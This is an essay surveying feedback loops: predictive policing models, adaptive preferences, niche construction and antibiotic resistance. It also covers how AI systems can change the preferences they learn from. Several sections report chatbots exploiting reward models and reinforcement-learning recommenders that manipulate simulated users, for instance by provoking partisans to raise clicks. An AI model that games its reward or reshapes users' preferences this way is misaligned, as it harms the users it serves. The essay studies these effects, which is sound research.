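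### When new data confirm the error

A system can do well on a proxy and badly on its goal without changing what people want. This ordinary form of Goodhart's law can occur in chatbot training. Engineers ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a "reward model" to predict which answer people will prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well with the reward model. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the chatbot may start giving answers unlike any that people compared, and that these can score highly while being less useful. Because people's tastes haven't changed, engineers could expose the problem by asking the same people to compare the new answers.

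In a self-reinforcing proxy optimum, a system scores well on its proxy but misses its goal, and its own effects keep it in that state. New data from the usual source won't reveal the problem, because the system helped produce that data.

### Patrols and crime records

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues showed mathematically how predictive policing, in which patrols follow recorded crime, can end in such a state. Their model has one officer, two districts and an urn that holds a red ball for each crime recorded in district A and a black ball for each crime recorded in district B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she finds a crime there, she adds another ball of that colour.

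Let *n*_A and *n*_B be the numbers of balls, and λ_A and λ_B the chances that a patrol in each district finds a crime. The chance that the day ends with a new record in A is

λ_A · n_A / (n_A + n_B),

and the formula for B is the same with the letters exchanged. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to equal its share of crime.

Suppose a patrol finds a crime 10 per cent of the time in district A and 11 per cent in district B. District B should then get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4 per cent. If both districts start with ten records and the next few all come from B, the numbers are as follows.

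| Records in A | Records in B | B's share of patrols | Chance that the next record is from B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 50.0% | 52.4% |
| 10 | 11 | 52.4% | 54.8% |
| 10 | 12 | 54.5% | 56.9% |
| 10 | 20 | 66.7% | 68.8% |

In the second row, the patrols are divided correctly, but the next record comes from B 54.8 per cent of the time, so B's share of the records tends to rise above the correct level. In the model, B's higher crime rate affects the records twice, first through where the officer goes and again through what she finds there. Ensign and colleagues proved that B's share of patrols tends to 100 per cent in the long run, however small the difference in crime rates. If the rates are equal, the share settles at a random level, with probabilities that depend on the starting records. With one starting record each, every split is equally likely.

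By a rough calculation from the update rule, B would reach 90 per cent of the records only after some 300 billion crimes, given average luck. It would get there sooner if the gap between the districts were larger or if old records were discarded. Ensign and colleagues ran the urn with estimated rates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods, where the one with the higher rate should have received 56.7 per cent of patrols. Each record had a 1 per cent chance of being dropped after each round, and over 1,000 simulated days the urns converged on sending every patrol to that neighbourhood.

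Crimes that residents report don't depend on where the officer goes, so they weaken the feedback loop. With reports and patrol discoveries weighted equally, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the busier neighbourhood about 60 per cent of patrols at the Oakland rates, which is still slightly too high. The calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate in both places, which Ensign and colleagues doubt.

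Their correction adds a step. When the officer finds a crime, she draws another ball and records the crime only if the ball's colour doesn't match the district she is in. If p_A and p_B are the districts' shares of patrols, the chances of a new record become

p_A · λ_A · p_B for A, and p_B · λ_B · p_A for B.

The first ball drawn from the urn sends the officer to A or B, and she records what she finds only if a second ball differs from the first. The rates of new records in A and B then both contain p_A · p_B, the product of the two areas' shares of patrols, so their ratio depends only on the crime rates. Suppose that B already gets 90 per cent of patrols and that crime rates in B and A are in the ratio 11 to 10. Without the second draw, new records would favour B by about 10 to 1. With it, the officer discards 90 per cent of what she finds in B and 10 per cent of what she finds in A, and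 the ratio falls to the correct 11 to 10. The urn then drifts back towards the right split. But if A has no records left, the second ball always matches the first and the officer records nothing, so the correction has to start before then.

The same filter also helped in simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program. In 300 year-long runs, the unfiltered program's patrol shares fluctuated wildly, while the filtered ones varied around the correct value. These results come from mathematics and simulation, so they aren't evidence of what any police force does today. They also assume that officers find crime at the true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail if they don't.

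The correction can recover the true crime rates because they stay fixed while the patrols move. When a recommender changes its readers' tastes, there may be no fixed set of tastes for a correction to recover.

### Adaptive preferences

Philosophers discussed this problem long before recommender systems existed. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. He uses the term "adaptive preference" for a desire that has adjusted to what is available. If satisfying desires were all that mattered, changing the fox's desire would be as good as giving him the grapes.

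Elster objects that the fox would plainly have done better with the grapes. He adds that if people's desires could adapt without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so their satisfaction couldn't help anyone choose between policies. Similarly, if a news site could make its readers like anything, every possible feed would eventually get perfect ratings, and the ratings would give its editors no reason to build one feed over another.

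Some adaptation seems fine. A Stoic may deliberately learn to want only what she can have, which Elster calls character planning, whereas the fox's desire changes without his noticing. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that the two cases differ but finds Elster's explanation inadequate. The difference can't just be that the fox's change is unconscious, since people don't consciously decide to become hungry either.

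Asking whether people endorse their own desires isn't enough either. Colburn takes an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman has grown up believing that she should obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of that reluctance. She approves of her desire to obey, but the reluctance may be more her own. A person's upbringing, or a recommender, can shape the values she uses to judge her desires.

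Colburn answers that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, which has an explanation the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on believing that the grapes were sour if he knew he believed it only because they were out of reach. This suggests checking a recommender by telling people how it has changed their interests and seeing which ones they keep. The check would miss some harm, though, because someone with a compulsion may know exactly how it began and still have it.

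### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, gave the problem a formal treatment. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a fixed reward function scores each step. They let the reward function vary with θ, which here stands for a person's state of mind, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action *a* can change both the state of the world, *s*, and the person, with probabilities

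T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ).

A person may value the same step highly in one state of mind and not at all in another, so a designer has to choose which state of mind, θ, to use when scoring it.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and values the first showing at −100. But it turns him into a believer, and he then values each further showing at 100. After three steps the total is 100, and it keeps growing. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, because no policy is best under every set of preferences Bob could come to have.

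In another example, from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but once he did, he would hate being a poet.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight possible objectives and found a case against each.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Makes Bob a believer, since he then approves |
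| Final reward | The person's at the end | Makes Bob a believer even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeps Bob a believer if he starts as one; makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Can still make Derek an unhappy poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often permits only inaction |
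| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Chooses clickbait, which pays at once and costs trust later |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose the set, and pursuing it can still lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Permits only inaction in Bob's case |

ParetoUD (Pareto-unambiguous desirability) requires a system to do at least as well as having no system, judged by every set of preferences the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it rules out any that could be improved by one set of preferences without becoming worse by any other.

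Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Carroll and colleagues match recommenders that use reinforcement learning to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Standard chatbot training is closer to final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have swayed them. A firm that learned Bob's preferences once and then kept optimizing for them would be using initial reward. Asking him again periodically might not free him from the theories, because once he believed them he would ask for more.

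Krueger and colleagues distinguished between removing an incentive to change preferences, as the myopic objective does, and adding an incentive to preserve them, as the constrained objective does. A myopic recommender may still show a reader a well-argued article that changes her mind. Under the constrained objective, the recommender would have to withhold the article if she would never have found it otherwise.

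The equations don't determine which changes are good. Suppose the system offered Bob piano lessons, which he hated at first and later loved. Every number could stay the same, but most people would think much better of the system. Carroll and colleagues' examples are simple, and show only that each objective can fail, not how often it would. In them, the designer knows all of the person's possible preferences and how they change, so the problem remains even for a firm that understands its users perfectly.

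### Judging how a preference changed

*Constructive Alignment* argues that ParetoUD is too cautious because doing nothing always passes its test. Along with the cap on influence, it proposes requiring that people, judging by their final preferences, do not reject what has happened to them. This requirement has the same weakness as final reward, because Bob, once converted, would not reject his conversion.

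Another of its constraints is that a system must not make the factual beliefs behind a person's preferences less accurate. This deals with Bob better, because it would rule out feeding him false conspiracy theories. It would also apply to the reader of crime stories if she came to overestimate her risk of burglary. Someone could check her estimate without deciding what she ought to enjoy reading. The constraint wouldn't help with the chess player, who has no such false belief. *Constructive Alignment* also calls for systems to keep people's options open when it is unclear what they want. It concedes that comparing people with how they would have developed without the system works badly if they were already heading for addiction or suffering discrimination.

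Other replies focus on how the change came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) apply a similar distinction to AI trained on people's moral judgements. They want the AI to follow legitimate changes in moral reasoning but ignore changes caused by inattention or bias. Someone could change an answer in the same way for either reason, so a record of the answers alone won't show which changes the AI should follow.

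*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) offers conditions that are easier to check: people have meaningful options, understand the consequences, can refuse or leave, can still revise their aims, and have a say in governing the system. An auditor could check most of these without choosing between a person's earlier and later preferences. The chess player's case would meet most of them if he could easily turn the recommendations off. Meeting them doesn't guarantee that he will sleep well, so the auditor would still have to measure his welfare separately.

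New feedback may be hard to interpret even when people are free to complain. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that AI can change what words such as "fairness" or "transparency" mean in practice, while the people giving feedback still use the old concepts. Retraining on their answers then misses distinctions that nobody needed before the system existed.

The labelling instructions in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with chatbots, count a change of values as distortion only if the user explicitly connects their regret or discomfort to the chatbot, for instance by describing how it talked them into a moral position. Unclear cases count as "unknown" or "no". This reduces false alarms, but it also misses any influence so effective that the person never regrets it, so it would miss Bob if he were happy with his conspiracy theories.

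## Does human niche construction repair the problems it creates?

Judged by survival and reproduction, people seem to have coped well with the changes they have made to their world, since far more of them are alive now than before farming began. Laland and Brown (2006), in *Niche Construction, Human Behavior, and the Adaptive-Lag Hypothesis*, use this record to argue that human niche construction mostly benefits the people who do it, and that further cultural or genetic changes usually relieve any problems it causes.

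They were answering evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who think that the human mind evolved for hunting and gathering in small groups and fits modern life poorly. All organisms have some adaptive lag, a mismatch between their traits or behaviour and their current environment, because evolution takes time. The dispute is about whether humans, who have changed their surroundings so quickly, have an unusually large lag.

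### The argument for repair

Laland and Brown begin with the fact that people build their world to suit themselves. A cup, for example, is useful to an animal with fingers and an arm that reaches its mouth, but not to most others. Clothes, fires and houses keep the temperature around a human body within a narrow range, much as a termite mound does for termite larvae. A family in a heated flat in Oslo may therefore feel about as warm as its ancestors did in Africa, even though those ancestors had almost none of the things in the flat.

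When people's changes to their environment cause problems, they usually respond by making further changes. Crowded towns with poor sanitation exposed their inhabitants to measles, smallpox and typhoid, and many towns eventually built drains, sewage works and water treatment plants. Laland and Brown also mention reservoirs for water shortages, vaccines for epidemics, and glasses for the short-sightedness that close reading triggers in some children. They expect such responses to come before any genetic change, because practices spread faster than genes.

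If no practice solves the problem, natural selection acts on genes, as it did among the Kwa-speaking yam farmers whose clearings bred malarial mosquitoes. To show that selection can work quickly, Laland and Brown cite a review of more than 2,500 measurements in 62 species, which found a median selection gradient of 0.16. At that gradient, an individual one standard deviation from the average in the favoured direction is about 16 per cent fitter than average. Selection of that strength would shift the average by one standard deviation in 25 generations, or about 500 years for humans.

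They cite population growth as evidence that all this keeps people well adapted. The human population exploded only after the Pleistocene, when most human evolution took place, and farming, technology and medicine drove the growth. If modern ways of life were mostly maladaptive, they reason, the population would be shrinking.

Laland and Brown don't think repair is inevitable. People still crave salt, fat and sugar, which were probably scarce for their ancestors, and many eat enough of them to become ill. The benefits Laland and Brown expect are mainly short-term, and go to those who change the environment or buy the results. Logging companies get rich and homeowners enjoy the timber while golden lion tamarins, small Brazilian monkeys, dwindle. Laland and Brown accept that such losses may eventually harm people too.

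### Who benefits, and for how long

In the 2014 exchange published by Scott-Phillips and colleagues, the biologists who debated Laland doubt that niche construction tends to suit the constructor in any species. Natural selection removes traits that lower fitness, but they see no similar process that filters organisms' effects on their surroundings. Parasites, for example, may compete so hard for a host's resources that they kill it sooner than they otherwise would.

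Laland replies that organisms whose activities harmed them on average wouldn't last. They change their surroundings according to information in their genes or what they have learned, and selection or further learning would remove information that did more harm than good. He concedes that this works best in the short term, because effects build up and a practice that helps the present generation may harm a later one. The sceptics remain unconvinced, and add that the reply doesn't cover an organism's effects on other species. Both sides think research could in principle settle the matter, but they disagree about how easily.

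Laland's filter is most convincing where harm soon falls on whoever causes it. A farmer who fouls his own well will probably notice and stop. He has less reason to stop if the filth flows to a village downstream, or if his irrigation leaves a little salt in the soil each year that will ruin the field for his great-grandchildren. Repairing that kind of damage depends mostly on people's ability to respond after the harm has appeared.

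### London's sewers

London's history shows how long a sanitation response like the one Laland and Brown describe can take. Cholera first reached the city in 1832. In the late 1840s, the sewer commissioners made householders replace their cesspools with drains that emptied into the Thames, from which several companies drew drinking water. Cholera epidemics killed about 14,000 Londoners in 1848–49 and more than 10,000 in 1853–54. In 1854 the physician John Snow traced a cluster of deaths in Soho to one public pump, but most officials continued to blame foul air.

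The summer of 1858 was hot, and the Thames stank so badly that members of Parliament could hardly use the rooms facing it. Within weeks they passed a law that let the Metropolitan Board of Works borrow £3 million to carry the sewage east, following a plan by its engineer, Joseph Bazalgette. A large pumping station at Crossness opened in 1865. London's last major cholera epidemic came in 1866 and killed more than 5,000 people, mostly in a part of the East End that the new system didn't yet serve.

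The sewers were an adaptive correction, judged by deaths from cholera. The law was passed 26 years after the first epidemic, and the last epidemic came eight years later. Tens of thousands of deaths had not been enough to get the sewers funded. They were funded because the smell reached people who had the power to pay for them and wanted relief themselves. Most of these people were wrong about how cholera spread, but the filth that smelled also carried the disease, so removing it to stop the smell also stopped the disease. If the water had been just as deadly but odourless, they might have waited much longer.

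The repair also moved some of the harm downstream of the city, where fewer people lived and none had Parliament's powers. The new sewers released untreated sewage into the Thames there for about two decades.

London is a favourable example because it survived. If disease or failed harvests emptied a town before anyone found a remedy, the town would be less likely to leave a record of what its people tried. So counting only the remedies that surviving societies found overstates how often people find one. Laland and Brown say that a population without the technology to deal with urban disease might have crashed. *Climate change adaptation and the back of the invisible hand* (Barrett and Armstrong, 2023) adds that culture can contribute to a collapse. Copying what most people do is often a good way to learn, but when conditions change, it can keep a whole group doing the wrong thing until the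 group dies out.

### Repair by natural selection

Laland and Brown say that the spread of the sickle-cell gene restored the yam farmers' fit to their environment. Standard population genetics gives a rough estimate of how much it restored. If people with one copy of the gene are fully protected against malaria, children with two copies all die of sickle-cell disease, and the gene has settled at a frequency of 10 per cent, then malaria must kill about 11 per cent of people with no copies.

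| Copies of the sickle-cell gene | Share of children | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 88.9% |
| One | 18% | 100% |
| Two | 1% | 0% |

Overall, 90 per cent of these children survive. Before the gene appeared, 88.9 per cent would have survived, and without malaria all of them would have. Natural selection has therefore made the population better adapted, but it has recovered only about one of the eleven percentage points lost to malaria. In this simple model, the share recovered always equals the gene's frequency, which is one tenth here.

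The genetic response can also persist long after its cause has gone. *Genes, Culture, and Agriculture* (O'Brien and Laland, 2012) compares two places to which Dutch settlers brought enslaved West Africans some three centuries ago. Curaçao has always been free of malaria, whereas the nearby South American mainland was swampy and full of malarial mosquitoes. By the mid-1960s the frequency of the sickle-cell gene was 18.5 per cent on the mainland and 6.5 per cent on Curaçao. Selection had presumably removed much of the gene from the island's population, but some children there could still inherit sickle-cell disease.

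The yam farmers may have found a partial remedy. Yams contain compounds that might relieve the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, and O'Brien and Laland suspect that the farmers first planted other crops and switched to yams after noticing the effect. They argue that the farmers' choice of crop would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. Their explanation is still a hypothesis, and even if it is right, the yams would have eased the symptoms but left the pools in place.

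The figure of 25 generations also assumes that selection pushes in the same direction throughout and that about a quarter of the variation in the trait is heritable, which gives a shift of 0.16 × 0.25 = 0.04 standard deviations per generation. Even then, a century would bring a shift of only a fifth of a standard deviation. The change happens because some people die early or have fewer children than others, so a reader who cared about welfare would hardly call it a repair.

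### What population growth measures

Laland and Brown wrote in 2006 that no decline in the world's population was expected for the foreseeable future. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* has since put the chance that the population will peak this century at 80 per cent, up from about 30 per cent in the estimates of a decade earlier. According to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024), the UN expects about 10.3 billion people in the 2080s and 10.2 billion by 2100.

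The decline has already begun in many countries. Arab News' *UN says world population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2080s* (2024) reports that a quarter of the world's people live in 63 countries whose populations have peaked. The United Nations projects that the combined population of these countries will shrink by 14 per cent over thirty years and that populations in another 48 countries and areas will peak by 2054. China's population may fall from 1.4 billion to 633 million by the end of the century.

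The world's population is still growing, which is consistent with the 2006 remark so far. But Laland and Brown also said that societies with low birth rates had stable or only marginally changing populations, and they took this as a sign of largely adaptive behaviour. A loss of 14 per cent in thirty years, or about half a per cent a year, might count as marginal. China's projected loss of more than half its people within a long lifetime is harder to describe that way. By Laland and Brown's test, much of modern life may turn out to be less adaptive than they thought.

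People in shrinking countries aren't necessarily worse off. Barrett and Armstrong point out that aggression can be adaptive in the biologist's sense and still leave people miserable. The United Nations notes that people in fast-growing populations often have more children than they want, while those in declining populations often have fewer. Population growth can therefore be partly a failure when judged by whether people endorse it.

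Population growth can also come from using up something that later generations will need. Laland and Brown call the success of human populations a fundamental cause of overexploitation and habitat loss. If a farming region doubles its population by pumping groundwater faster than rain replaces it, that growth will make the society look well adapted until the wells run dry.

### How harmful practices spread

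People don't always abandon practices that reduce their survival or reproduction. Laland and Brown report an explanation from Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd, who study cultural evolution. It is hard to find out whether a practice is good for you, so people often adopt what others do without checking. This usually serves them well, but some harmful practices spread along with the useful ones. A yam farmer could plant what his neighbours planted much more easily than he could find out whether his clearing caused fevers, which would have required comparing villages over many rainy seasons and ruling out differences in diet, water and luck.

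Practices can also spread between people who aren't related, which weakens the connection between a practice and its effect on reproduction. Suppose a tenth of the population prefers small families and has two children per couple, while everyone else has four. If children follow their parents, the share preferring small families falls to about 5 per cent in the next generation. But if teachers and friends persuade one in ten of the other children to prefer small families, the share rises to about 15 per cent. Laland and Brown cite a 2004 model by Yasuo Ihara and Marcus Feldman that uses cultural niche construction to explain the evolution of small families, and a later one that connects education with the spread of contraception. Small families and education could reinforce each other, because parents with fewer children can pay for more schooling, and schooling exposes those children to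 more people outside the family.

Small families lower fitness in the biologist's sense, but many people want them and benefit from them. A practice that hurts its followers can spread as well. Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2011), in *Runaway cultural niche construction*, simulated 3,600 people on a grid, each with a patch of ground. Some follow a practice that enriches the patch but lowers their own chance of survival. A resource on each patch changes from one generation to the next according to

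Rₜ = 0.7Rₜ₋₁ + 0.2E + 0.1,

where *E* is 1 if the occupant follows the practice and 0 otherwise. Without the practice, the resource settles at one third. With it, the resource climbs to 1.

As in the basic population model, version A of a gene does better where the resource is above 0.5, and version a does better where it is below. People mate and settle close to home, so the practice spreads along with A, much as a building gene spread along with a useful gene in Silver and Di Paolo's simulation. Rendell and colleagues found that under a wide range of conditions the practice could become universal even when it reduced its followers' fitness, or when children with one parent who followed it had a less than even chance of adopting it.

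O'Brien and Laland conclude that planting crops, in this case yams, may have spread partly because it promoted disease, since malaria favoured carriers of the sickle-cell gene, who were also the planters. The simulation shows that this could happen, but real yam farming may have spread simply because people were hungry.

People sometimes continue a practice they all know is harmful because anyone who stopped alone would be worse off. In Barrett and Armstrong's example of revenge killing, a family that refuses to retaliate may look weak and suffer further attacks, so each family does better by continuing, although all of them would be better off if the killing ended. Barrett and Armstrong call such outcomes "the back of the invisible hand", after Adam Smith's image of self-interest serving the common good. Ending such a practice requires many people to change together, which usually takes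 deliberate organisation.

### Traps

A response to a shortage can make it worse. *The Anthropocene condition* (2024) explains that when hunters deplete their preferred prey, they benefit from tools and techniques for catching a broader range of species, and that these worsen the depletion. At each step people solve the immediate problem, as Laland and Brown would expect, but become more dependent on finding another solution.

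*Degenerative techno-cognitive niches* (Bertolotti and Magnani, 2014) uses the term "degenerative niche" for an environment that people built to make life easier but that now makes it harder. The thing meant to help must itself cause the failure, and going back must be impossible or seem so. Seeming impossible matters in practice because people who wrongly believe they can't go back won't try.

Jørgensen, Jansen and colleagues (2024) tried to list such cases for the whole world in *Evolution of the polycrisis*. Biologists speak of an evolutionary trap when an animal prefers something that harms it, as when seabirds eat plastic that resembles their food. The "Anthropocene traps" on the list are global, and are defined by harm to human well-being instead of reproduction. To qualify, a trap must have grown out of something that was useful at first. It must be harming well-being, or researchers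 must have suggested that it will. It must also contain a mechanism that makes it harder to leave.

The list came from exercises at the Stockholm Resilience Centre between 2020 and 2022. Twenty-eight staff members named 61 processes that drive global change, ten of the paper's authors proposed traps, and two workshops reduced the proposals to 14. The traps include the pursuit of economic growth at the expense of well-being, dependence on fossil-fuel infrastructure, nuclear weapons, misinformation and overconsumption. Another is automation that departs from human needs, for which the researchers used AI and robotics as the indicator.

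Three of the authors then judged how far each trap had progressed, using published data and their own expertise. In their scheme, a new practice begins, spreads around the world, does damage that distance or delay conceals, and finally becomes locked in. They judged that eight traps had reached this last phase, another four might have, and two, including automation, had not. They also assessed each trap's effect on every other trap, and rated 45 per cent of these effects as reinforcing and only 3 per cent as dampening.

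The list is based on informed judgement, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a first step. They were looking for traps, so they did not count the global problems that people have solved. Laland and Brown's examples are mostly problems with known solutions. We can't estimate from either set how often repair succeeds. Experts in London in 1850 might reasonably have listed sewage as an urban trap, but Parliament paid to remove it a few years later.

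Global problems are harder to solve than London's in one respect, because competition between groups has often favoured those that cooperated well, and the world as a whole has no rival. Waring, Wood and Szathmáry (2024), in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene*, argue that human evolution has favoured ever larger groups that exploit their environment more heavily. They think that protecting the biosphere will probably require legal and technical systems shared by the whole world, but that the same evolutionary processes may obstruct such systems.

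### Antibiotic resistance

Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate their phases with antibiotic resistance. Antibiotics have saved many lives, but using them also favours resistant bacteria. Scientists recognised the danger almost at once. In 1940, before penicillin was in general use, Edward Abraham and Ernst Chain reported a bacterial enzyme that destroys it. Alexander Fleming, who had discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that people who took too little of it could breed resistant microbes. At one London hospital, the share of staphylococcus infections that resisted penicillin rose from about 14 per cent in 1946 to 59 per cent in 1948.

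Antibiotic resistance remains a problem more than eighty years after Abraham and Chain's report. The Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance Project estimated in 2024 that resistant bacteria directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021. It forecast 1.91 million such deaths for 2050.

For several decades chemists kept finding new antibiotics, so doctors could switch drugs when an old one failed. For their patients, this was the kind of cultural repair that Laland and Brown describe. But it also reduced the pressure to prescribe less, and bacteria evolved resistance to the new drugs too. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that resistance keeps advancing in an arms race rather than settling at a bad but steady level. The arms race is hard to stop because giving up antibiotics would also kill people.

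The harm from antibiotic resistance is harder to notice than the smell of the Thames. A doctor sees that a treatment has failed but can't tell whose earlier prescriptions led to the resistance. A patient who takes an antibiotic for a cold suffers almost no harm from the mistake, but it may harm a stranger years later. The people who could act also have weaker motives than Parliament had in 1858. Resistant bacteria cross borders, so a country that restricts its use of antibiotics shares the benefit with countries that don't. A drug company earns little from a new antibiotic if doctors sensibly keep it in reserve.

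Authorities with enough power have made some progress. In 2006 the European Union banned giving antibiotics to healthy livestock to speed their growth. No body has similar authority over the whole world, and in 2024 governments at the United Nations agreed only to aim for a 10 per cent cut in deaths associated with antibiotic resistance by 2030.

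## Do recommender systems change the preferences they learn from?

Many people believe that recommenders change their users' tastes, but this is hard to show. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the best-known version of this belief in *Human Compatible* (2019). He argues that software rewarded for clicks does best by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict, rather than by showing them what they already like. Since he thinks people with extreme political views are more predictable, he expects such software to make its users more extreme. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, trace their work to his remark that the algorithm learns to modify "the user's mind" to increase its reward.

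Russell argues that feeds change what people do, that feeds change what people want, and that training for clicks produces software that picks items because of how they will change people. The first claim could be true without the second, and the first two could be true without the third.

Researchers can test the first claim by randomly giving similar people different feeds and comparing what they do. To test the second, they must then give both groups the same choices, as Google's long-term ad study did, because otherwise the groups may behave differently only because their options differ. Testing the third requires comparing two versions of a recommender. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) imagine training the same recommender in a world where its recommendations had no effect on anyone's later preferences. If the real recommender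 would ever choose a different item from the imaginary one, it is exploiting what they call user tampering.

Click logs can't show whether a recommender system has changed someone's preferences. Suppose a news site shows a reader 10 crime stories among every 100 items and she clicks on 2 of them. A year later it shows her 40 and she clicks on 8. Her crime clicks have quadrupled, but she still opens one crime story in five. If she had clicked on 12 of the 40, she might have become more interested in crime stories, the site might have become better at finding the ones she always liked, or there might have been a murder trial in her town. Even if her tastes had changed, the log would look the same whether the software chose those stories because she was likely to click on them or because of their effect on her tastes.

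*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) describes an experiment, involving 8 million users of an Indian video platform, that replaced personalised feeds with randomly picked posts. Because these posts were random, people's responses to them measured their own demand for hostile content more clearly than responses to personalised feeds would.

### Simulated users

Researchers can look up a simulated user's preferences because they programmed the user. Krueger and colleagues' toy news site was an early such simulation, but it used population-based training. Kasirzadeh and Evans wanted to test reinforcement learning, which large platforms had begun to use for recommendations.

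Their recommender makes 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each user has a separate chance of clicking on each source. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, starts at 40 per cent for left-wing articles and 10 per cent for each of the others. Showing a partisan user an article from the opposing side raises that user's chance of clicking on articles from their own side, to a maximum of 75 per cent. The recommender's only data are which items it has shown and which got clicks. It is trained by Q-learning, set here to count later clicks as well as the next one.

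With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning their politics. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on, and spent the second half showing them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It recommended mostly what the centrist user already liked, because nothing in this model could polarise a centrist.

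Such a strategy gains clicks only if users react strongly enough. Suppose each right-wing article multiplied the strongly left-wing user's 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article by 1.1. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing articles followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the first seven would raise that chance to its 75 per cent ceiling. If each right-wing article multiplied the chance by only 1.02, starting with them would reduce the number of clicks.

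Kasirzadeh and Evans based the reaction on studies in which seeing opposing views made people more partisan. Other field experiments have found that such exposure makes people less partisan, and a recommender would gain nothing by provoking users who react that way. A simple alternative did about as well in the simulation by recommending at random for the first third of the session and then sticking with whichever source had earned the most clicks per recommendation. Although this strategy was safer for users, the Q-learner kept returning to provocation when retrained.

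In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried to predict, before a recommender is deployed, how it would change users' preferences. In their simulation, a user's preferences are a direction, like a compass bearing, and the user values items more the closer they lie to that direction. Users usually pick the items they value most. They also drift towards preferences that the feed seems likely to satisfy, though they give some weight to what they like now.

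All users started with preferences near 130 degrees. Carroll and colleagues made users' choices less random when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender could score higher by shifting preferences there. They trained one recommender for immediate engagement and another for engagement over the whole session. A third was also trained for long-term engagement, but its training gave equal weight to how much users would have valued its choices under two other sets of preferences: those they began with and those they would have developed if recommendations had been random. The table gives total scores for the items users chose.

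| Recommender | Scored by current preferences | Scored by initial preferences | Scored by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement with the added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender had the highest engagement, but its users came to choose items that would have had negative value to them at the start. The short-term recommender also shifted users' preferences, though less. The added terms prevented most of the shift. They also reduced engagement by about 30 per cent, which Carroll and colleagues describe as slight but few companies would accept willingly.

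A real company couldn't look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. When they used the inferred preferences, the long-term recommender's three scores added up to 8.91 instead of the correct 6.33, but it still ranked below the recommender with the added terms. The method has to assume how people choose given their preferences, and a wrong assumption makes the estimates worse.

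Carroll and colleagues say they set up their simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. Both simulations therefore show that reinforcement learning can find and use a way to change people if one exists and increases the reward enough. Experiments on people are needed to learn how they actually respond to recommendations.

### Ratings and videos

For *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) ran three laboratory experiments on anchoring, people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just seen. In two of the experiments, participants rated television programmes immediately after watching them. The system's predicted rating influenced the ratings people gave. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019), a paper on how to display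 ratings, reports that such predictions also affect economic behaviour.

Anchoring can distort a system's data even if nobody's taste changes. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme three stars but sees a prediction of four and gives it three and a half. The system's recorded error falls from one star to half a star, and the next version trains on the inflated rating. But the viewer may not have enjoyed the programme any more than they would have without the prediction, and may never watch another like it. Ratings collected minutes after a viewing can't show whether the influence lasts.

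YouTube became the main test case for the idea that recommendations lead people step by step to extreme views. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and varied how politically slanted its recommendations were. Across four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, more partisan recommendations had no detectable polarising effect on attitudes. Participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The experiments can therefore test whether one evening's recommendations change someone's politics, but they provide little evidence about the effect of several years of recommendations.

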